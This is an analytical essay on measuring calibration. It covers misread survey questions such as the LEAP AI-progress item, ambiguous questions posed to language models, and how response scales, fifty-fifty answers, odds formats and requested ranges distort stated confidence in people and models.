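Nobody knows how many experts took the item literally, but it would have been easy to read it another way. The text between the question and the scenarios told respondents to select the scenario that "best represents your views", which asks for their own opinion. The scenario descriptions then ran for about two pages. Murphy and colleagues themselves described the task inconsistently, in one passage presenting it as forecasting whether the average panelist would call progress slow, moderate or rapid.

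One superforecaster who had taken the survey also cited the results to Bouchard as probabilities. He later apologised and explained that he had read the numbers as the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. He thought his mistake was decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. That seems fair, although one case doesn't show how common the mistake was, and he may have answered the survey correctly and then misremembered the question.

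By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new sentence matches the question as written, but it describes the experts' views accurately only if they also read the question that way.

The institute asked about the panel's vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a result that can be used to score and reward forecasts. One of the researchers also argued that it is useful to separate experts' own views from their views of the field. A panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still predict how everyone else will vote. The item was one of 18, so an error in it had little effect on the report's five main findings.

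The critic accepted the last point and the value of having questions that can be scored, but replied that one number can't separate the two views. An expert who predicts 50% for "rapid" may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and the panel will judge it correctly, or that the panel will vote at random whatever happens. The institute's arguments are good reasons to ask about the panel, but they don't justify reading the answer as a probability of rapid progress.

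The institute has since changed its wording. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The instructions were to consider both how capable AI might be and how much experts might disagree about it. Yet the paper's main text describes the answers as probabilities that the world will end up in each scenario, again omitting the panel. Respondents also saw the average predictions from the earlier survey, which may have pulled their answers towards those averages.

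The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The heading above that result says most experts expect such AI before 2100.

In a confidence evaluation, this kind of misreading looks exactly like miscalibrated beliefs. If the expert in the example answers the simple question and writes 23%, while the best prediction of the vote is 37%, the answer is 14 points too low. If this happened on many such items, an evaluator would conclude that the expert underestimates unlikely outcomes, even if the expert's beliefs were well calibrated.

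### Ways to detect a misread question

The most direct check is to ask respondents to restate the question in their own words. An expert who restates the LEAP item as "how likely is rapid progress?" has shown that they misread it. But people can repeat the original wording even if they answered a different question, and a restatement can be as vague as the question. Two people may both say "the biggest bone", with one thinking of length and the other of weight. Restating a question also makes people read it more carefully, so those who do it before answering will probably misread it less often than everyone else, and the check will underestimate how common misreading is. It's better to ask straight after the answer, while they still remember what they were thinking.

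Respondents can also think aloud as they work towards an answer, which can show that an apparent misreading is really a false belief. Another LessWrong survey asked when Thomas Bayes was born, and most answers were far too late. One respondent explained that he had estimated when Bayes's famous essay was published and assumed that Bayes was then in his thirties. Bayes would have been 62, but he had already died. The respondent understood the question but made a bad inference, so any overconfidence was genuine. From the answer alone, an evaluator might have guessed that he had confused Bayes's birth with the start of his career.

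Thinking aloud takes a lot of time, so evaluators can usually ask only a few people to do it. It can also miss a misreading that happens instantly, since someone who never notices a second meaning has nothing to say about it. Written explanations are easier to collect, and the LEAP panelists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation over the first three surveys. But an explanation of why AI will advance quickly is compatible with all three readings of the item. The explanations are more useful for showing how people understood the scenarios. According to one of the report's authors, some respondents thought that the slow scenario had already happened, while Bouchard considered it close to human-level AI.

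A comprehension check is a question about the task with a known answer. For the LEAP item, an evaluator could use Bouchard's example: "You are 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose 'slow'. What should you write?" Anyone who answers 51 has confused the share with the probability. Those who answer 30 can make the distinction when someone points it out, but they may still have overlooked it in the survey. Asking the check before the survey also teaches people how to read the item, which improves the data but hides how often they would otherwise have misread it.

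Murphy and colleagues checked indirectly for careless reading among members of the public. They compared those who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast poorly, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other. If careless reading had pushed the forecasts in one direction, the two groups would probably have differed. But the comparison can't rule out a mistake that good and bad forecasters make equally often, and even a superforecaster had misunderstood the LEAP item.

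Another approach is to give different wordings of a question to random halves of the sample. In a survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. Respondents also gave machines an even chance of outperforming people by 2047 when asked about "tasks", but by 2116 when asked about "occupations".

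The two wordings may be different questions, because people might reasonably think that an occupation involves more than a list of tasks. Different answers therefore don't prove that half the sample misread the question. A difference between paraphrases shows that the wording matters, but not which version people understood as intended. If the answers agree, both halves may have made the same mistake.

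The last method is to ask a second question whose answer has to fit the first. The LEAP critic proposed asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario, and then what share of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened. If the evaluator also asks what share would choose "rapid" if it didn't happen, the three answers give $p$, $h$ and $m$, from which the evaluator can calculate what each expert should have written for the original item. For example, if an expert's answers are $p$ = 23%, $h$ = 86% and $m$ = 23%, the formula gives 37%. If that expert wrote 23% for the original item, they had probably answered the simple question instead.

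This check can reveal a contradiction but can't show which answer is wrong, and respondents may simply not have done the arithmetic. Whether the answers fit together also depends on which statistic the question asked for. Suppose a forecaster expects the economy to grow by about 7% a year if AI progress is rapid, which she considers 30% likely, and by about 2% otherwise. Her average forecast should be 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 2, or 3.5%. Karger and colleagues, whose survey has this structure, instead asked for the median, the value that growth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Most of her probability is close to 2%, so a median of 2.3% is reasonable. An evaluator who thought it should be 3.5% would have misread the question.

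None of these methods is reliable alone, but asking a dozen people to restate the question before the evaluation began would probably have caught the LEAP problem. After an evaluation has finished, the evaluator can still ask respondents what they thought the question meant, but they may have forgotten. Whatever the method, the evaluator should apply it to right answers as well as wrong ones, because someone can misread a question and still happen to match the key.

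### Unclear questions and unknown answers

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons a respondent can be unsure of an answer. The uncertainty is *epistemic* when they lack the knowledge and *denotational* when they don't know what the question means. One of the paper's examples is "Where does the new fallout game take place?" Someone may know the setting of every game in the Fallout video game series and still not know which one the questioner considers new. Someone else may realise that the question is about *Fallout 76* without knowing that it takes place in Appalachia.

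The probability of an answer combines both kinds of uncertainty:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{meanings}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{meaning}) \times P(\text{meaning} \mid \text{question})$$

If a respondent is 70% sure that the question means *Fallout 76* and 95% sure that this game is set in Appalachia, their confidence in "Appalachia" should be 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%, assuming no other game is set there. A respondent who reports 95% has ignored the possibility of having misunderstood the question.

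Cole and colleagues tested whether a language model's confidence reflects both kinds of uncertainty. They ran Google's PaLM on questions that people had typed into Google Search. Human annotators had already labeled each question as clear or ambiguous and written out the possible meanings of the ambiguous ones. For the ambiguous questions, examples in the prompt showed the model how to write down an interpretation before answering.

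The researchers measured confidence in several ways. One was the probability the model assigned to its output. For another, they sampled ten answers and counted how many matched the model's main answer.

| | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.7% | 44.8% |
| Calibration error (ECE), output probability | 0.141 | 0.316 |
| Calibration error (ECE), repetition | 0.103 | 0.120 |
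| AUROC, output probability | 0.843 | 0.731 |
| AUROC, repetition | 0.830 | 0.821 |

On clear questions, the two measures separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. On ambiguous questions, output probability did much worse, while repetition barely changed. Cole and colleagues conclude that a model's answer probabilities are somewhat helpful for detecting missing knowledge but not for detecting unclear questions. Output length partly confounds the comparison, because the interpretations sometimes made the output longer, which lowers its probability whether or not the question is ambiguous.

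The model was only slightly better at recognising ambiguity than if it had called every question ambiguous. Its best method classified 58% of questions correctly, compared with 53% for that baseline. This may be partly because clear and ambiguous questions don't form separate groups. "Where is the world cup going to be?" seems clear to someone who wants to know the host country, but a fan who lives there may be asking about the cities.

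PaLM is several generations old, and newer models may well do better. Newer models stated higher confidence after Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which suggests that their stated confidence responds to some defects in a question. But this result is an average over many repaired questions, so it doesn't show that a model can pick out an unclear one, and the repairs may also have made some questions easier.

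When a model writes out its reasoning, an evaluator can check there for how it interpreted the question. If the reasoning includes the possibility that "tallest mountain" refers to height from the base, and the model then answers "Mauna Kea", the cause of the error is obvious. This check takes little enough effort to apply to every answer, but the reasoning may not include an interpretation, and even if it does, the answer may not follow from it.

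Cole and colleagues have some evidence on that last possibility, because they scored the ambiguous questions in two ways. The loose method accepted an answer that was right under any listed meaning, while the strict method required it to be right under the meaning closest to the interpretation the model had written. With the strict method, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 41.9% on the main set and from 35.7% to 29.1% on questions whose answer depends on the date. So the model gave an acceptable answer that didn't match its own interpretation on about 3% of the main set and 7% of the date-dependent questions. Some of these may be matching errors, since the researchers found the closest meaning by counting shared words.

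A better test for models is to ask for both the interpretation of the question and the answer many times in separate sessions, which is impossible with people because they remember the question. If the interpretations vary, the question is unclear to the model. If the interpretation stays the same while the answers vary, the model probably doesn't know the answer. The evaluator can then spell out the intended meaning and ask again. Suppose a model is 85% confident on a set of questions and gets 60% right, then gets 80% right at the same confidence once the wording is explicit. The clearer wording has removed 20 of the 25 points of apparent overconfidence, so most of the gap came from misreading the questions. This test fails if the new wording also gives away part of the answer.

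### Whether a misreading counts against the respondent

The case for counting misread questions when measuring calibration is that other people rely on stated confidence. Someone who says "99%" is telling them they can trust the answer, and a wrong answer harms them just as much whether it comes from misunderstanding or ignorance. Everyone knows that they sometimes misread questions, so they should allow for it in their stated confidence. If a respondent misreads 3% of questions and gets all of those wrong, at most 97% of their answers can be right. Stating 99% throughout would then be overconfident by at least two points, even if the respondent correctly answered every question as they understood it.

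This argument is strongest when confidence is close to 100%. A respondent who says 60% already allows a 40% chance of being wrong, so a 3% chance of misreading hardly matters. For a respondent who says 99%, a 3% chance of misreading is larger than the entire 1% they allowed for error.

On the other side, answers to a badly written question are better evidence about its author than about the respondents. If half the respondents misunderstand a question, the group would have to roughly halve its confidence to be calibrated on it. They had no way of knowing this, because a wrong interpretation usually feels like a right one. In the LEAP case, the institute's own researchers described their question incorrectly, and it would be unreasonable to expect the panelists to have been more careful. Counting such cases as miscalibration also makes the result depend on who wrote the questions, so the same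 person could appear overconfident in one evaluation and well calibrated in another without any change in belief.

Each argument is right about a different kind of question. People can learn from experience how often they misread ordinary questions, so it is reasonable to expect them to allow for that, but not to anticipate an unusually bad question that looks like all the others. Whether to count a misreading should therefore depend on what the evaluation is for.

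If an evaluation is meant to tell users how far to trust a respondent's stated confidence, it should count misreadings. Its questions then need to be about as unclear as the ones users ask. Annotators judged more than half of the questions in the collection behind Cole and colleagues' experiment to be underspecified. A test that uses only carefully edited questions could therefore make a model look much more trustworthy than it would be in practice.

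If the purpose is to find out what respondents believe, or to compare the calibration of their beliefs, misreadings shouldn't count. The evaluator should set aside answers to a different question, or score them against the question the respondent had in mind, and report how many there were. The evaluator should identify these answers without knowing whether they were right, because otherwise it is too easy to excuse embarrassing errors as misunderstandings.

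When the goal is to improve a model, the evaluator should keep misreadings but record them separately. A model that misses a question's second meaning needs to learn to ask what the user wants, or to lower its confidence when it can't ask. Training it to be less confident about everything would also lower its confidence on questions it understood.

An evaluator can find out whether the question or the respondent is at fault by asking several careful readers, who have no other part in the evaluation, to each restate the question. If nearly all of them give the intended meaning, a respondent who missed it was probably careless. If they disagree, the question needs rewriting, and answers to the old version are poor evidence about anyone's calibration.

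The LEAP survey was meant to find out what experts believe, so misreading its scenario item shouldn't count against them. When the panel votes in December 2030, the institute will be able to calculate how far each expert's prediction was from the result. That difference won't measure the calibration of their beliefs if they thought they were giving the probability of rapid progress.

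## Finding out what the reported number means

A respondent who has understood the question and formed a belief about the answer still has to express that belief in the form the evaluator asked for, usually a number from 0 to 100. The evaluator reads the number as a probability, but the respondent may have meant something looser, such as "no idea" or "pretty sure". The evaluator can test for this by changing only the response scale or the wording of the confidence request and checking whether the implied belief changes.

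### How the test works

The evaluator gives two random groups the same questions, asks each group for its confidence in a different way, and converts both sets of reports to probabilities. Large random groups have nearly the same beliefs on average, so a clear difference between the converted reports must come from the scale. A single model can answer both versions in separate sessions.

Suppose both groups get 65% of the answers right, and mean stated confidence is 78% on one scale and 70% on the other. Confidence then exceeds accuracy by 13 points on the first scale and 5 on the second, so at least one of the conversions is wrong, though the test can't show which.

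AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, is a safer guide to which scale to keep than the size of the gap. Choosing the scale with the smaller gap assumes that the respondents are well calibrated, which is what the evaluator was trying to find out. If both scales recorded the same beliefs in the same order, AUROC would be equal on both. A scale with a clearly higher AUROC has captured information that the other one lost.

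Sometimes the wording of a confidence question makes no difference. Graham (2022), in *Abridged appendix to Measuring Misperceptions?*, describes a survey in which 939 people answered two-option questions about American politics and the economy. After each answer, a random half saw "How likely is your answer to be correct?" and the rest saw "How sure are you about that?" Graham found no systematic difference between the two wordings. However, both groups used a scale from 50 to 100 with labels at each end. A blind guess between two options is right half the time, so 50 was the correct response for anyone who was guessing. The two wordings might have produced different responses on a scale that started at 0.

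### "Fifty-fifty" as a way of saying "no idea"

Surveys that ask for percentages tend to get too many 50s, even about unlikely events such as dying from breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess to the phrase "fifty-fifty," which people use to mean they don't know. Some people write 50 for the same reason when they have to come up with a percentage themselves. Respondents who thought aloud in interviews often used the phrase that way. In two studies, the excess vanished when the researchers offered a scale with explicit response options.

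People's explanations of their answers fit this account. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asked whether each number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People said they didn't know more often after answering 50 than after giving other numbers. The answers they explained this way were also less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists.

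Comerford (2021), in *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism*, cites a starker case from the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. Some respondents gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75. When asked immediately afterwards whether they thought they were as likely as not to reach that age, 63% of them said no.

When a respondent reports 50% to mean "no idea", the size of the error depends on the type of question. With two options, 50% is the right confidence for a blind guess. With four options it is 25 points too high, and with an open-ended question it is almost 50 points too high. If a fifth of someone's answers are blind guesses marked 50, they add 5 points to the gap between average confidence and accuracy on a four-option test and about 10 on an open-ended one, even if the respondent knows the guesses are probably wrong.

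The largest comparison of response formats is by Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*. They put 18 questions about health and the weather to 5,366 Dutch people and randomly assigned each person to one of three formats. Respondents entered a percentage in an empty box, clicked on a line from 0% to 100%, or clicked on the same line with a magnifier that opened around their first click so that they could pick a more exact number.

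| Share of all answers | Empty box | Line | Line with magnifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, as recorded | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| 50, after rounding to whole numbers | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| 0, 50 or 100, as recorded | 31% | 5% | 5% |
| 0, 50 or 100, after rounding | 32% | 15% | 20% |

The rounded figures are the fairer comparison because clicks on the line were recorded to two decimal places. Without rounding, someone who aimed for the middle and hit 50.13 was not counted as answering 50. Even the rounded figures may exaggerate the improvement, since a click aimed at 50 can easily land on 51.

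The average answer hardly changed. People put their chance of dying within ten years at 24.0% in the box, 24.6% on the line and 23.8% with the magnifier. The averages could stay this close even if the format changed how people answered. Earlier comparisons suggested that people who write 50 for "no idea" in an empty box will choose almost any number when they see a line. If those numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, their average is still 50.

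So the line may partly hide the problem. Blind guesses that used to cluster at 50, where an evaluator could see them, are now spread along the calibration curve. They make high ratings look overconfident and low ratings underconfident, and their total contribution to the confidence gap stays the same.

But the line did more than scatter the guesses. Four months later, Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked who had been vaccinated against flu. The correlation between vaccination and people's earlier estimates of their risk without a flu shot was 0.27 for the box and 0.38 for the line. Most of the other correlations were about equal across formats, but the few clear differences between the box and the two visual formats all favoured the visual ones, which wouldn't have happened if those formats had only added noise.

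The response format also affects comparisons between groups. With the empty box, 15% of answers from people who scored low on a numeracy test were 50, compared with 10% of answers from people who scored high. With the line, the difference was smaller, at 10% and 7%. An evaluator who used the box for a four-option test could easily conclude that less numerate people have less realistic beliefs, when some of the difference is only in how they say "I don't know".

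Replacing the numbers with words is unlikely to help. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 people on a standard scheme that assigns numerical ranges to phrases such as "likely". People's interpretations matched the scheme better when they saw numbers, with or without the phrase, than when they saw the phrase alone. Numbers also reduced the fifty-fifty effect.

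### Correcting for the extra 50s

If the answers have already been collected, the evaluator can estimate how many of the 50s are surplus. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, developed two procedures for this. Each estimates how many 50s the respondents would have given on an explicit numerical scale, then moves the excess to other numbers. According to Comerford, the excess goes where answers are unusually scarce compared with a smooth curve. The researchers checked the procedures against their own earlier data, then applied them to judgments by experts on groundwater pollution.

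This corrects the overall distribution, but it can't identify which individual 50s meant "no idea". A calibration curve pairs each rating with a right or wrong answer, so the evaluator can't redraw it from the corrected distribution alone. The evaluator can still use the estimate to work out what accuracy to expect. Suppose 130 of 1,000 answers on a four-option test are rated 50, and the counts of nearby ratings suggest that about 60 would be normal. The other 70 are probably blind guesses, a quarter of them right. Even if the 60 real 50s are perfectly calibrated, only about 37% of the 130 answers will be right. Accuracy of 37% is therefore no evidence of overconfidence, but accuracy of 25% would suggest that the real 50s were too high.

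Deleting all the 50s is simpler, but it removes good answers and leaves bad ones. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, showed this with a telephone survey of Americans from 1999 to 2001. Interviewers asked people to imagine investing $1,000 in a mutual fund and to name the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth a year later. They then asked for the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts.

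Someone who named $600 and $1,100 would first be asked about $500. Their answer should be close to 100%, because they have just called $600 the lowest possible value. Gouret allowed up to a 10% chance of falling below that value, since people use "lowest possible" loosely. An answer of 50% is then at least 40 points too low, and Gouret classed answers that far off as uninformative.

Gouret could run the check on 878 of the 1,231 respondents, because the first amount fell outside the range they had named. At least 65% of all the 50s carried no information. But deleting every 50 would still have left at least 30% of the answers that Gouret identified as uninformative, most of them ordinary-looking multiples of five or ten.

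Some of those answers may have been sensible replies to a different question. Over the phone, a person could take "worth over $500" to mean a profit of $500.

### Rounding and uneven use of the scale

Most people round their percentages. Gouret notes that economists commonly treat a multiple of ten, such as 30, as standing for anything from 25 to 35, and other multiples of five as accurate to within 2.5 points. If everyone rounds to the nearest ten, the mean can be off by at most 5 points, so rounding can't explain a gap of 20. The mean is usually off by much less than 5 points because the errors cancel, except at the top of the scale. Beliefs spread evenly between 95% and 100% average 97.5%, so a respondent who writes 100 for all of them will look overconfident by 2.5 points.

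A harder problem is that the same change in belief can change the reported number more on one part of the scale than on another. Comerford looked at 37,512 people over 50 in 14 European countries and Israel who had estimated their chance of living another 11 to 15 years. Overall, 14.1% answered 100%, but the share ranged from 4.8% in the Czech Republic to 24.8% in Ireland. It was 24% in Denmark and 8.2% in Belgium, although life expectancy was a year lower in Denmark.

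Comerford doubts that national differences in optimism explain this. He argues that if they did, answers of 0% and 100% should have a strong negative correlation, and the correlations were weak, between −0.04 and −0.13. That argument doesn't work because each person gave only one answer, and when only about 5% of answers are 0% and 14% are 100%, the most negative correlation possible is about −0.09. The contrast between Denmark and Belgium is better evidence, though Danes could still be more optimistic.

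Uneven use of the scale can make equally calibrated groups look different. Suppose everyone reports 20 plus 0.6 times their belief, so that a belief of 20% becomes 32 and a belief of 60% becomes 56. A perfectly calibrated person will then look overconfident by 12 points on questions they get right 20% of the time, and underconfident by 4 points on questions they get right 60% of the time. If one group gets harder questions than another, it will seem more overconfident.

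Comerford thinks this is why English men seem more optimistic about their survival than women, and older people more optimistic than younger ones. The survey asked men and older people about events that were less likely for them. When Comerford allowed for this, the differences disappeared. An evaluator can take the same precaution by comparing two groups, or two models, on questions they get right equally often.

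This precaution removes false differences between groups, but it doesn't show whether the distortion they share is in their reports or in their beliefs. Comerford attributes it to the reports and finds that correcting for it makes the percentages better predictors of deaths, raising a standard measure of fit from under 3% to over 6%. But the same correction would also improve the predictions if people sincerely overestimated small chances and underestimated large ones.

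### Percentages and odds for unlikely events

The largest effect of a response format comes from a survey about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The survey asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%.

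In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X". They first saw ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for tails on a coin flip, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. The median estimate for extinction was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

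A reader of the institute's post, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, called this "incredibly strong evidence of anchoring bias", meaning that people start from whatever numbers the question brings to mind. The result does show that the question had an enormous influence on the answer. But the follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so neither can take the blame alone:

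| | No list of rare events | List that includes rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not asked |
| "1 in X" | not asked | 1 in 15 million |

One reader suspected that the change in examples mattered more than the change in format. Another thought the format would have a large effect by itself, because people mostly hear odds in connection with lotteries and percentages in connection with things like elections. To help settle this, the first reader proposed showing one group the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group common examples as "1 in X", such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident.

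The answers are weak evidence that the examples mattered. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the 1 in 10 million for becoming president, so many people may have looked for an event about as unlikely as extinction and started from its probability.

It's also possible that most of these people had no probability in mind before the survey asked for one. They would then have made up both numbers on the spot, and there would be no underlying belief for an evaluator to call calibrated or miscalibrated. Experts who have thought about the question for years are probably less suggestible. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected this and expected superforecasters to handle odds better than the public. A reader replied that there was still plenty of reason for concern, because if odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate only a thousandfold, their 1% would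 become 1 in 100,000.

The institute later planned a project to *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*. Researchers studying health risks had already run into the same difficulty. Bruine de Bruin and Carman recount that they first tried a scale with an enlarged section for chances below 1%, but critics objected that it pushed everyone's answers down, much as a list of rare events might. A 2011 study of swine flu risks avoided this by showing an ordinary scale first and enlarging the bottom only for people who had already answered between 0% and 1%. Fewer people then settled on 0%, and the answers better predicted their attitudes and reported behaviour.

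That method seems sound, but it only refines answers that are already low. Someone who says 5%, the median answer in the extinction survey, would never see the enlarged section.

We have good reason to distrust percentages for rare events, even without knowing the right format. In the Dutch survey, people who typed a percentage gave an average of 10% for their chance of catching flu and dying of it that winter despite having a flu shot. The true figure is far below 1%. The two visual scales did no better, with averages of 12% and 11%. More than half of the typed answers to this question were 0, 50 or 100, and a few 50s are enough to raise an average that should be close to zero.

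### How language models use a confidence scale

Evaluators can run many more versions of this test on language models. Dai and Wang asked six main models to answer 3,136 questions and rate their confidence on scales with different ranges and numbers of steps. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common ratings made up most of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

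Dai and Wang take this last kind of gap as a sign that the favourite number is a default output. But a genuinely overconfident model would produce the same gap. Changing the scale gives better evidence.

On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of reports fell clearly outside the range, depending on the model. Multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of reports, although only 7 of the 36 whole numbers in the range are multiples of five. The number a model writes evidently depends partly on habit.

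The scale's labels can also influence the number a model gives. In one variation, Dai and Wang reversed the labels for GPT-5.2, so that the lowest number meant certainty and the highest meant no confidence. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. If GPT-5.2 had been writing 95 regardless of the labels, the reversal would have turned its most confident answers into its least confident ones, so it must have been using the labels.

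Most of the scales ran from "no confidence at all" to "absolute certainty". To compare them, Dai and Wang converted each rating $c$ on a scale from $l$ to $u$ with the formula

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c-l}{u-l}$$

If the evaluator treats the result as a probability, as a calibration score does, this assumes that the bottom of the scale means a 0% chance of being right, that the top means 100%, and that every step in between is worth the same. The first assumption is doubtful. A person can have no confidence at all that a coin will land heads and still know that the chance is 50%. On a four-option question, a model with no confidence in its guess has a 25% chance of being right. If the lowest rating means a blind guess with a chance $g$ of being right, and the steps are equal, the formula becomes

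$$\text{implied belief} = g + (1-g)\,\hat{c}$$

On a scale from 0 to 20, the two readings of the bottom rating give these results for a four-option question:

| Rating | If 0 means "certainly wrong" | If 0 means "blind guess" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 25% | 43.75% |
| 10 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 18 | 90% | 92.5% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

The choice of reading matters little for models that nearly always give high ratings. A model with a mean rating of 18 would look 2.5 points more overconfident under the second reading. A cautious respondent with a mean rating of 5 would look almost 19 points more confident, enough to turn apparent underconfidence into overconfidence.

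Scales that start higher cause a different problem. Dai and Wang also tried a range from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence. If a model still writes 90 to mean 90%, rescaling turns its rating into 75%. The models did tend to stay near the top of the range, and Dai and Wang report that the ratings became much less informative.

Part of that result may come from the conversion. Dai and Wang's main measure of information counts a rating as "high" if it converts to more than 0.9, or 0.95 in a second version. The 0.9 cutoff corresponds to 90 on the usual scale but 96 on the scale from 60 to 100. A model that writes 95 for its surest answers on both scales would lose its high ratings on the narrower scale without changing its behaviour. AUROC would avoid this problem because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

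Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which every model's ratings were more informative than on the usual scale. Expected calibration error (ECE) was also lower for all six main models, by 0.02 to 0.04. Since the questions were the same and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, this looks like miscalibration that came from the scale. For two models on one set of questions, however, Dai and Wang also calculated ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin instead of bins of equal width:

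| Model | Scale | ECE, bins of equal width | ECE, equal numbers per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

The improvement from the new scale shrinks from about 0.03 to 0.003 when every bin holds the same number of ratings. When nearly all of a model's ratings are 90, 95 or 100, the result depends heavily on where the bins begin and end, and the new scale may mainly have moved ratings across those boundaries. An evaluator who tries several scales should therefore also compare the plain confidence gap, which doesn't use bins.

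### Asking about effort and ability

"Confidence" may be the wrong word to use with models. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including confidence, their ability to do the task and the effort it had taken. The prompt didn't define any of these terms.

Confidence was usually not the best predictor of whether a model had succeeded. On the standard tasks, the best of the seven ratings beat confidence by 10.1 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On the harder tasks, the advantage was 6.7 and 8.9 points, respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage because the researchers picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results, and the best of the seven can never be worse than confidence. But effort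 and ability were repeatedly the best predictors. Effort also improved predictions when the researchers added it to confidence, a comparison that doesn't depend on choosing the best rating afterward.

Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best on tasks that mainly required recall. That makes sense, since a long calculation has more steps where an error can occur, whereas a model can produce a false date with no effort.

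These results suggest that models have information about their likely mistakes that they leave out of their confidence ratings. Some of the miscalibration could therefore come from how models report their confidence. But effort may predict failure only because it reflects how hard the task looks. A model could detect that a task was hard and still believe it had succeeded, as people often do, in which case the belief itself would be miscalibrated.

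Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that effort gave less over-optimistic predictions than confidence. This is weaker evidence than the AUROC results, because effort isn't a probability. To compare it with accuracy, someone has to decide what chance of success each effort rating stands for, and the question given to the model doesn't specify this. An effort rating of 4 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean that the model expects to be right 60% of the time.

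## Questions that ask for a range

Some confidence evaluations set the confidence level in advance and ask the respondent for a range to match. For example, the evaluator asks for a lower and an upper limit that the respondent is 90% sure contain the population of Peru. The 90% is the *nominal level*, the chance that the range should have of containing the truth. The evaluator collects many ranges and calculates their *coverage*, the share that contain the truth. If 90% ranges have a coverage of 60%, they are too narrow, and the respondent looks overconfident by 30 percentage points.

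People look much more overconfident when asked for a range than when asked for a single answer. According to *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, people's 90% ranges usually contain the truth only 40% to 60% of the time. Single answers given with 90% confidence are typically right about 75% of the time.

Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, asked both kinds of question about the area of an irregular shape. Respondents estimated the area and said how likely their estimate was to be within 10 units of the truth. They then gave a low number that they thought the area had only a 5% chance of being below, and a high number that they thought it had only a 5% chance of being above.

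| | 783 people recruited online | 305 business school alumni |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal level of the range | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage of the range | 38.8% | 28.8% |
| Gap | +51 points | +61 points |
| Confidence in the single estimate | 49.6% | 57.5% |
| Share of estimates within 10 units | 7.4% | 39.3% |
| Gap | +42 points | +18 points |

The range produced the larger gap both times, but the single estimates were also overconfident, so the format can't explain all of the overconfidence. Each respondent judged only one shape. If it looked smaller than it was, nearly everyone would have missed in the same direction, and the exact percentages may not carry over to other shapes.

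One reason for the difference is that the evaluator chooses the confidence level in a range question. A respondent who doubts a single answer can rate it at 60%, but one asked for a 90% range can express doubt only by widening the range. If the respondent overlooks the 90%, or doesn't know how wide a range it calls for, the evaluator still scores the answer as a claim to be 90% sure.

### Changing the level to see whether the range moves

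The evaluator can test for this by asking for ranges at several confidence levels. If a respondent's belief about a quantity follows a bell curve, their 90% range must be 2.4 times as wide as their 50% range, and their 99% range 3.8 times as wide.

Imagine two respondents whose best guesses are equally accurate. One ignores the level and gives the same range whatever the evaluator asks for. The other uses the level correctly but has beliefs half as wide as they should be. With errors that follow a bell curve, their coverage could look like this:

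| Nominal level | Coverage if the respondent ignores the level | Coverage if beliefs are half as wide as they should be |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 26% |
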